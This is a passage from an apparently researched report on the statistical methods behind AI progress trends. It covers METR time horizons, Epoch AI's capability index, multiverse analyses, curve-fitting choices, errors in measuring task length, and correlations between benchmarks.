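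Choosing an end date has since become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the revised suite as nearly saturated. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its tracker in April. In the tracker's latest log entry, from 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about values above 16 hours. A series has to run past 2025 to include the newest models, but it then ends with its least reliable values.

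### When a longer window reverses the result

The length of a time window can change the direction of a result as well as its size. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, version of 1 September 2026) gives an example from the prices companies charge for using AI models. It measures how fast the price of a given level of capability has fallen, and estimates capability from benchmark scores much as the ECI does.

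Zhu takes several months of prices at a time and fits this equation:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month) + error

The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month terms, δ, measure how prices changed each month for models of equal capability. Zhu then moves the window forward by a month, refits the equation, and adds the newest monthly change to the index. Refitting allows the premium for capability to change over time, which it did.

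Price can mean the price per token, the small unit of text that companies use for billing, or the price per completed task, which is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses. Reasoning models use many more tokens, so the price of a task can rise while the price of a token falls.

With a seven-month window, the price per token fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%. The price per task rose by 0.47 log points a year, or about 60%, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a 36% fall to a fourfold rise. The gap between the two rates was 0.98 log points, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.95. With a 13-month window, the price per task instead fell faster than the price per token.

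Zhu doesn't treat the 13-month result as evidence because it has too few monthly changes under a rule Zhu had set in advance. The task data cover only 17 months, and a 13-month window produces its first monthly change in month 13, which leaves five changes in total. A seven-month window produces 11. The two versions therefore differ in the period they cover as well as in window length, and either difference could explain the reversal.

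Setting the rule in advance prevents an analyst from picking whichever window gives the more interesting answer, but the answer can still be imprecise. The interval for the seven-month gap only just excludes zero, and two other methods, which ignore that both series use the same prices, give intervals that include zero. The evidence that token prices fell is much stronger. They fell in windows of 7, 13 and 25 months, although the rate varied from 0.41 to 0.77 log points a year, or from about 34% to 53%.

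## Fitting many defensible curves to the same data

If each of the five choices behind a trend line (benchmarks, models, dates, vertical scale and curve) has three reasonable options, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible trend lines. Changing one choice at a time covers only 11 of them, which are the original and two alternatives for each choice. This method can miss a result that changes only when two or more choices change together, such as the start date and the curve.

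### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Psychologists have developed two closely related methods for trying every combination. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed listing the reasonable ways to prepare the data, building a dataset for each combination and running the same analysis on each one. Their example was a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity. On fertile days in the original study, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. The p-value was 0.012, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would appear about 1% of the time if fertility had no effect.

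To get that result, the original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile and whether a woman who was dating one partner counted as single, and make three similar choices. The reasonable options give 180 combinations, 60 of which are inconsistent. Only seven of the other 120 gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. In a second study, 88 of 210 combinations did. Many of the differences in that study came from how the analysis classified women's relationships, so a clearer survey question would make future results much less arbitrary.

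Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, also vary the statistical model. Their method has three steps:

1. List all specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another.
2. Run them all and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath that show which choices produced each one.
3. Test whether the whole set of results would be surprising if there were no effect.

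They tried this on a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Their 1,728 specifications gave estimates from one fewer death to 12 more. Most had the sign the original researchers predicted, but only 37 supported the finding. For the third step, they repeatedly shuffled the names among the storms and reran all the specifications to see what the curve would look like if names had no effect.

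METR's published doubling times form a small specification curve. Across two task suites and three start dates, the results from shortest to longest are 89, 109, 131, 165, 196 and 196 days. The latest start date gives the shortest doubling times and the earliest gives the longest, while the two task suites are mixed through the ordering.

The shuffling test would need to change for AI trends, because shuffling release dates among models would only test whether there has been any progress at all, which nobody disputes. To test for an acceleration, an analyst could simulate models that improve at a steady rate, run every specification on them and count how often the results show at least as much acceleration as the real data. Ho and colleagues ran similar simulations, but with only one method of analysis.

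Neither method can determine which specifications are reasonable, and Simonsohn and colleagues expect researchers to keep disagreeing about that. But a specification curve can show whether two researchers disagree about which methods are valid or have reported different results from the same set of specifications.

The share of specifications that give a certain result depends on which specifications the analyst includes, so it isn't the probability that the result is true. Adding five similar accelerating curves to the list will increase the share that show acceleration, just as splitting a benchmark in two increases its weight in an index.

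Some choices don't belong in the same multiverse. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a criticism that most multiverse analyses don't justify their options, and that indiscriminate ones can become "black holes". Changing the start date of an AI trend, for example, changes the question being answered, so the gap between a doubling time since 2019 and one since 2024 isn't all uncertainty. Choosing between two ways of weighting tasks is much closer to arbitrary.

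AI systems have made it easy to run many analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, none of them about AI trends. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third as invalid. Even among the rest, agents with the same data and question reached opposite conclusions. Agents encouraged to search for supporting results supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that it was implausible. AI agents could therefore run the full set of defensible analyses of an AI trend in an afternoon, or help someone find the one that gives the result they want.

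### The first sensitivity analysis

Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of an AI progress trend, in which all five choices vary together, but several studies have done parts of such an analysis.

Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt at this in METR's original paper. They varied the task weights, the strength of a penalty in the curve fit and the type of regression, and found that the trend was not sensitive to any of them. Using an 80% success rate instead of 50% also made little difference, changing the doubling time from 207 days to 204.

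Changing the tasks mattered much more. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs that includes estimates of how long each fix takes a person. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too short for the easier bugs, because the estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code. That would make the horizons of weaker models too short and the trend too steep.

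A choice that hardly affects the slope can still matter for individual models. One such choice, the penalty, was the mistake that METR corrected in March 2026.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) and got dates from mid-2028 to mid-2031. They warn that these dates depend on the trend not changing.

### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration probably comes closest to a multiverse analysis. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures, using four ways of choosing the data points, for a total of 128 combinations. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch built the last two with the same kind of equation as the ECI, but used results on individual questions.

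In the table, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are values that the fit estimates.

| Curve | Equation | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest | Steady within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Steady, with at most one change of pace |
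| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speeds up by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speeds up by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Speeds up without limit as t nears t₀ |

In METR's data, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so the straight line means exponential growth and the exponential curve means doubling times that keep getting shorter.

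#### How the curves competed

A curve with more adjustable values usually fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores of later models. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curve and repeating the comparison after each addition, until it ran out of data. This method is called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch calculated errors over several periods but decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the next six months.

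Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. In those fits, reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

Epoch also repeated the comparison with one data point left out at a time or, for daily data, a block of 10% of the days, to check whether each winning curve still came first. It also counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these tests, so with 20 data points, one test would be enough. Several accelerating curves did well on each measure, and Epoch concludes that the data aren't enough to determine a precise growth rate.

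These curves predict very different futures. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, so the reasoning split predicts steady progress at the new, faster rate. The exponential predicts that progress will keep speeding up, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a particular date. Over six months, though, they can be almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose one curve rises by a steady 14 ECI points a year, while another starts at the same rate but speeds up by 2 points a year every year. After six months they differ by a quarter of a point, much less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score, but after three years they differ by 9 points.

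#### How strong the evidence is

The forecasting test gives better evidence of an acceleration than a good fit to past data would. But the reasoning split benefits from hindsight, because Epoch chose its curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models would matter. The first ECI forecasts also use data from before any reasoning model existed, and Epoch doesn't explain how it produced a separate line for reasoning models.

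Epoch also constrained all the smooth curves to be straight or bend upwards. The reasoning split and the piecewise line could show a slowdown, but no smooth curve could level off. The study therefore does not directly test whether progress has begun to flatten, though it provides good evidence that progress was faster after 2024 than before.

WeirdML V2 is weak evidence against a general acceleration, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch also suggests that the benchmark might really be different, because models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions AI developers haven't concentrated on training models for. This is plausible, but Epoch has not tested it.

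### METR's alternative fits

METR fits curves twice to produce its trend. The first fit turns each model's results on individual tasks into a time horizon, and the second fits a line to those horizons. In March 2026, METR tested how much the horizons depend on the shape of the success curve used in the first fit. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6 because the shape matters most for a model so close to the limit of the task suite.

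METR's standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. These failures have a large effect because the fit minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each outcome. A failure adds 6.9 to that sum if the predicted success rate was 99.9%, but only 0.7 if it was 50%. The large penalties make the whole fitted curve shallower, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon.

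Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried 11 alternatives to its standard curve. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on any task, some were less sensitive to individual surprising results, and others made few assumptions about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon than the standard curve, and many gave a longer 80% horizon. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

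To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR's headline method does, seems to add more noise than information. The shared-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours instead of 12.

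#### Errors in the human times

All of these fits treat the human time for each task as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length. When researchers estimated a task's length instead of timing someone doing it, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

Random errors in the recorded task times can make the horizons of the strongest models too long. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose times are too high, just as the highest scores in an exam tend to include some good luck. In one of two corrections it tried, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

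The second correction, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), works backwards from the effect of extra errors. METR added more random error to the task times, recalculated the horizons 200 times for each amount of error, and fitted this relationship:

horizon with extra error ÷ original horizon = e^(βλ)

Here λ is the amount of error added, as a multiple of the error already in the data, and β measures the added error's effect on the horizon. Setting λ to −1 removes the existing error and gives an estimate of the horizon with exact times. METR's adjusted figures for Opus 4.6 are below. The unadjusted figures can be calculated from the percentage changes it reports.

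| Success curve | Unadjusted 50% horizon | Adjusted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic with a maximum success rate of 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull (a curve from survival statistics) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The adjustment brings the four curves much closer together, which suggests that errors in task times cause much of their disagreement. But the size of the adjustment is very uncertain. Adding as much error as METR thinks the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR can't rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

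METR found little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for the errors would mainly lower the end of the series. It doesn't report a corrected trend. As a rough guide, if horizons doubled every 89 days for two years and the last one were lowered by 36%, the doubling time calculated from the first and last values alone would rise to about 97 days. The choice of curve and the errors in task times therefore affect the estimated length of job a new model can do much more than the estimated speed of progress.

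#### One flexible curve for all models

METR's standard method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and instead estimates a flexible curve for converting human time into difficulty, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR had tried flexible curves with little success, but it had fitted a separate curve for each model. Nguyen and Fithian used the same curve for all models, so each model's results helped determine its shape.

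Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time tasks take humans, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new method made better predictions than the single-slope logistic on all 12 measures, which combined four ways of scoring predictions with three ways of weighting tasks. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals.

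Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their model also estimates each AI's ability on an abstract scale, without converting it to time. After rescaling, these estimates are almost identical to METR's original estimates of the logarithm of the horizon. This suggests that the faster growth in METR's figures since 2024 reflects a real increase in performance on these tasks, not just models crossing the flat stretch. The flat stretch is more worrying for future trends, because difficulty might rise slowly or quickly among tasks longer than today's longest. Horizons would then grow faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI development.

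### Is the exponential really an S-curve?

An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, reaches its fastest growth at an inflection point, and then levels off at a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues considered this possibility and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and put it in the past, on 6 June 2025. Their equation was:

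horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The value γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and the date of the inflection point. The data were the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

The ceiling of a sigmoid is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's original task suite, horizons were a little under two hours for o3 in April 2025 and a little over two hours for GPT-5 in August. A sigmoid that passes near both and has its inflection point between them must have a ceiling of roughly four hours.

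#### Errors in hours and errors in log hours

METR's exponential and this sigmoid differ both in shape and in the definition of error used to fit them. Kwa and colleagues minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to recent models.

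GPT-2's horizon is two seconds and o3's is 110 minutes. If a curve predicts half the true value for both, it misses GPT-2's horizon by one second and o3's by 55 minutes. A least-squares fit squares these errors, so o3's counts about 11 million times as much as GPT-2's. It also counts about 750 times as much as the same proportional error for GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes. A fit to raw times therefore depends mostly on the last year or so of data, and it can be wrong about early models by a factor of 50 with almost no increase in its total squared error.

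Fitting the logarithm of the horizon is the better choice if measurement errors are proportional to the horizon, as METR's roughly are, at about a factor of two in each direction. But it is easy to miss the start of a plateau with such a fit, because the newest model falling a quarter below the trend counts no more than GPT-2 missing it by the same factor. Someone who wants to know whether growth has recently slowed has a reason to give recent models more weight, but the answer then depends on very few models.

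The definition of error also affects how well the curves seem to fit. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error in raw time of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledge, the comparison is unfair, since only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error. They also calculated both errors on the data used for fitting, so the figures don't show which curve forecasts better.

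#### What later models showed

Results from newer models show that growth didn't level off where the sigmoid predicted. METR's revised task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a fair ceiling on the new suite would be about six hours instead of four. Opus 4.6, released the month the paper appeared, has a horizon of 12 hours. That figure stays above six under METR's alternative curves and under its correction for errors in task times. It falls below six, to a little over five hours, only when METR applies that correction and also drops the public tasks. METR estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

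The sigmoid's failure isn't evidence that METR's original exponential was right, because later horizons also grew much faster than a seven-month doubling time implies.

#### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which progress comes from two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is a model's quality without reasoning, and "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning training, which is zero if it had none. Each follows its own sigmoid, or S-curve. The idea is that bigger models and more data drove progress until those gains faded, after which reasoning took over. When one technology multiplies the effect of another, a series of S-curves can look like one long exponential. In the fit, base quality passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

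This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off while the exponential keeps rising. METR's published series stops in May 2026, at the limit of what its tasks can measure, so it can't yet show whether the predicted slowdown has happened. The model's forecast was already too low by early 2026, as was the exponential, for the same reason, but that doesn't rule out a later plateau at a higher level.

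Ge and colleagues support the idea with a mathematical proof about a simplified version, in which overall capability is a product of several sigmoids that rise one after another. Capability grows exponentially before the first inflection point and is flat after the last. But its percentage growth rate can only fall, because the logarithm of a sigmoid always curves downwards, and so does a sum of such logarithms. The simplified version therefore can't produce the faster growth in METR's horizons since 2024. The model they fitted to the data can, because it includes reasoning as an additional boost.

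Ge and colleagues openly state the two-part model's most important assumption, that progress will flatten without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They say the data can't settle whether such a breakthrough will come, and they consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

### Four trajectories that fit equally well

A separate Bayesian reanalysis, which runs to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), found the same problem with METR's revised data. A Bayesian analysis combines prior assumptions with data and gives a range of probable values for every unknown. This one estimated the difficulty of the tasks, the ability of each AI model and the path of ability over time in a single step, so uncertainty about individual models carried over into the trend. It compared four paths:

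- linear: horizons grow exponentially;
- quadratic: doubling times get steadily shorter;
- power law: growth can speed up or slow down, and here it sped up;
- saturating: ability levels off.

All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. But their forecasts were very different, because the first three eventually reach any horizon, while the saturating path almost never reached one month of work.

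A METR researcher objected that the revised data cover only recent models, and that some of these paths would probably fit the trend since 2019 poorly. The author then added METR's older results and refitted the model. The scores still differed by only about three points, although none of the smooth paths fit the change of pace around 2024 well.

The near-tie is limited evidence about which path AI ability follows, because when the analysis leaves out one result, it can still estimate that AI's ability from its results on many other tasks, whichever path is assumed. Epoch's method of forecasting later models is a harder test of the path, and on METR's horizons it favoured the faster line for reasoning models over a single straight one. Epoch did not test a saturating curve, though, so its results don't rule one out.

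The reanalysis also shows that "80% success" can mean an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. These differ because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average is about as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, but 97% on the easier half of one-hour tasks and 35% on the harder half. Its chance on a randomly chosen one-hour task is then only 66%. The 80% horizon is therefore longer for typical tasks than for random ones, about ten times as long in this analysis.

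METR researchers replied that their own method is closer to the second meaning, which matters more to someone handing over real work. One of them, a statistician, had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis overstated how much tasks of the same length differ, because it treated estimated human times as no less reliable than measured ones.

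A tenfold difference in the starting point has a fairly small effect on long-range forecasts. The author estimated when models would reach an 80% horizon of 125 years of human work. Averaging the two accelerating paths with equal weight gave a date of about June 2030 for typical tasks and April 2031 for random ones. Assuming steady exponential growth instead delayed these dates by about 1.7 years, and on the saturating path that horizon stayed almost entirely out of reach.

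## What the mix of subjects does to an index

Epoch AI found faster progress since 2024 in the ECI, in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics benchmarks. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the ECI probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Faster progress in a few subjects could therefore explain all three results, even if AI models kept improving at the old pace in everything else.

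AI may be improving faster in mathematics and coding than in other subjects because reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best when a computer can check the answers, for example by comparing them with a known number or running tests on code. Business strategies and lesson plans are harder to check. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of April 2024 roughly coincides with a growing focus on reinforcement learning at the leading AI companies.

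If mathematics and coding made up half of the ECI's effective weight and nothing else had sped up, progress in those two subjects would have had to become 2.8 times as fast to produce the 90% acceleration that Epoch measured. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one. However, WeirdML V2 also consists of coding tasks and is the only measure without a speed-up, so automatic checking can't be the whole explanation.

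### Time horizons outside software

The widest comparison of subjects is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). METR ran almost no new tests for it, relying instead on public scores from nine existing benchmarks. It estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people and fitted the same kind of success curve as in its main study. For multiple-choice tests, it added a minimum score to account for guessing.

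The curve has two unknowns for each model, the time horizon and the steepness β. In METR's main study β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR estimated both unknowns where it had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups of tasks. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

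| Domain | Examples of benchmarks | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
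| Video understanding | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | – |

A doubling time of two months means 64-fold growth a year, six months means fourfold, and 20 months means only about 1.5-fold. Even so, METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Models were far behind at using a computer, but they were improving at about the usual speed. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or a little under two years of progress at four months per doubling, and METR also put computer use about two years behind. Clumsy tools may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page directly.

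These results make it unlikely that the fast growth on METR's own tasks was peculiar to them. They are much weaker evidence about subjects where answers are hard to check, because contest problems and multiple-choice science questions are among the easiest to mark. Self-driving is the only domain whose data didn't come from a benchmark, and it also has the slowest growth. That fits the suspicion that benchmarks overstate AI progress, but driving differs from answering questions in so many ways that this one case can't show whether they do.

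METR also compared how fast each domain was progressing but did not examine whether those rates had changed. Checking whether the 2024 acceleration was general would require rates from before and after that year in every domain, and several of these benchmarks are too new for that. For example, the earliest model with a LiveCodeBench score in METR's data is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

#### How much the doubling times depend on guesses

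If every task in a benchmark takes people equally long, the number of doublings between two scores is inversely proportional to β. Assuming β is 0.6 when it is actually 1.2 would therefore make growth look twice as fast as it is. METR found an error of this kind on LiveCodeBench, where it could compare its rough method with the full one. The true β was much higher than 0.6, and the rough method gave a steeper trend. On METR's own tasks the two methods agreed more closely, usually within 25% and always within a factor of two.

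Estimates of how long tasks take humans can matter as much. METR had no timings for the Mock AIME, a 15-question exam that lasts 180 minutes. A METR researcher who had sat the real exam several times assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives times from about 5 to 24 minutes. METR then adjusted these times for the chance that a good student fails, using estimated success rates that fell from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. If it divided by the success rate, as it did for OSWorld, the last question became a four-hour task, almost 50 times as long as the first instead of five times. Progress from solving only the first question to solving the last would then count as 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3 over the same number of months. The Mock AIME's doubling time of about three months, among the shortest in the study, is based on these estimates.

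METR left some subjects out of its main analysis because time horizons didn't suit them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because long videos aren't much harder than short ones. METR excluded a benchmark if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. The comparison therefore covers only subjects in which longer tasks are clearly harder for AI.

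METR adds that people may build benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect progress soon, which would leave out areas where progress is slow. As an example of a gap, it points to management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, which hardly appear in the data.

METR (2026) revised its software tasks but doesn't appear to have repeated the comparison across domains, so the horizons in the table are out of date. The longest horizon on METR's own tasks has since grown from about 100 minutes to at least 16 hours. One later estimate, for WeirdML, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, within the range METR found for software and reasoning. It is based on language models' guesses of how long the WeirdML tasks would take people.

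### Why high correlations don't mean equal speeds

The best argument for a single index is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's method notes swap these last two figures and give the number of benchmarks as 15, apparently by mistake.

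A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. This gives someone choosing between models a good reason to trust a single number.

A high rank correlation between subjects is a poor reason to assume that they improve at the same rate, because ranks don't show how far apart the models are. In the earlier example where only coding speeds up, each year's model is still better than the last at both coding and everything else, so the two rankings are identical and the rank correlation is exactly 1. Even an ordinary correlation, which takes distances into account, would be 0.99.

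Two abilities can also correlate highly just because both improve over time. Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that both rise by 14 points a year, with individual models scattered around each trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between them would be about 0.85 among models released evenly over three years, but about 0.40 among models from a single year. Epoch AI warns of this effect and gives two examples. Its METR data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

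Correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are also noisy, since some pairs have only five models in common. Two random orderings of five models have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. The median over all the pairs is less noisy, but it still reflects both shared ability and shared release dates.

Epoch AI also compared each benchmark with the ECI itself and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are less informative than they seem, because each of those benchmarks is used to calculate the ECI.

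### Claudiness

Principal component analysis can show what a single number misses. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation in the data behind the ECI. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a measure of general capability.

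The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model carries out a task on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35). It gave negative weights to a video test, VideoMME (−0.35), a test of visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

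The evidence for this component is thin. Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape and found that the second component of the real data was only slightly larger than chance would produce. Epoch also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are. But Ho and colleagues, using a different method, found that Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which is consistent with Claudiness.

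Claudiness varies by company rather than by release date. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 came out more than a year apart, yet both are among the five least Claude-like models. The component therefore isn't evidence that progress in coding sped up in 2024. It can still distort a trend line. If a Claude model takes the record from an OpenAI model on an index with many coding tests, part of the jump comes from the companies' different strengths.

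The first component isn't neutral between subjects either. Measured by squared weight, mathematics and coding tests account for at least 43% of this "general capability" component. The name is reasonable for this collection of benchmarks, but a collection with more tests of writing or medicine could have produced a different component.

#### One ability or many?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each ability to meet that demand.

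The difference matters to anyone who reads an index as a measure of AI in general. In the deep world, a faster rise in mathematics and coding should show up in nursing and management too, whereas in the contingent world it would show up there only if developers had also worked on those subjects. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to see whether scores on a new benchmark of some unusual skill follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

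Researchers disagree about how many abilities underlie language models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. One found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and the other found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are too narrow.

An August 2026 extension of the ECI measures four abilities separately: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work on long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a version with a single ability. Some of that advantage probably comes from including human test-takers, who do well on the puzzles and badly on the science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. In its results, progress on long practical tasks seemed to speed up with the latest releases, and progress on the puzzles and science showed no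 sign of slowing.

A result like this could show whether one subject has accelerated without the others, but the data can hardly support it. Only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without extra assumptions, such as that each new release in a family is probably better than the last, repeated runs of the same statistical model produced different sets of abilities. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed 18 older or smaller AI models differently on the practical tasks than the other six did.

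### Benchmarks that AI companies report

Training could favour particular benchmarks as well as particular subjects. AI companies may train their models on tasks that resemble well-known tests, or publish scores only for tests on which their models do well. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking whether models seemed more capable on benchmarks that companies report than on benchmarks they don't.

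They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight AI companies had published a score on it. Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had the most results. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, then repeated this with different anchors.

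Models averaged 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress. Ho and colleagues then split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor to see how often chance produced a gap as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with an average of 0.22, so they found no statistically significant evidence that companies were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

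With only 19 benchmarks, the test had about a one in five chance of detecting a true gap of 0.12 units. This estimate assumes that the gaps from random splits followed a bell curve, in which case the p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.15 units. The observed gap would then have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. The result rules out a very large advantage on reported benchmarks, but it is compatible with no advantage or one of several months.

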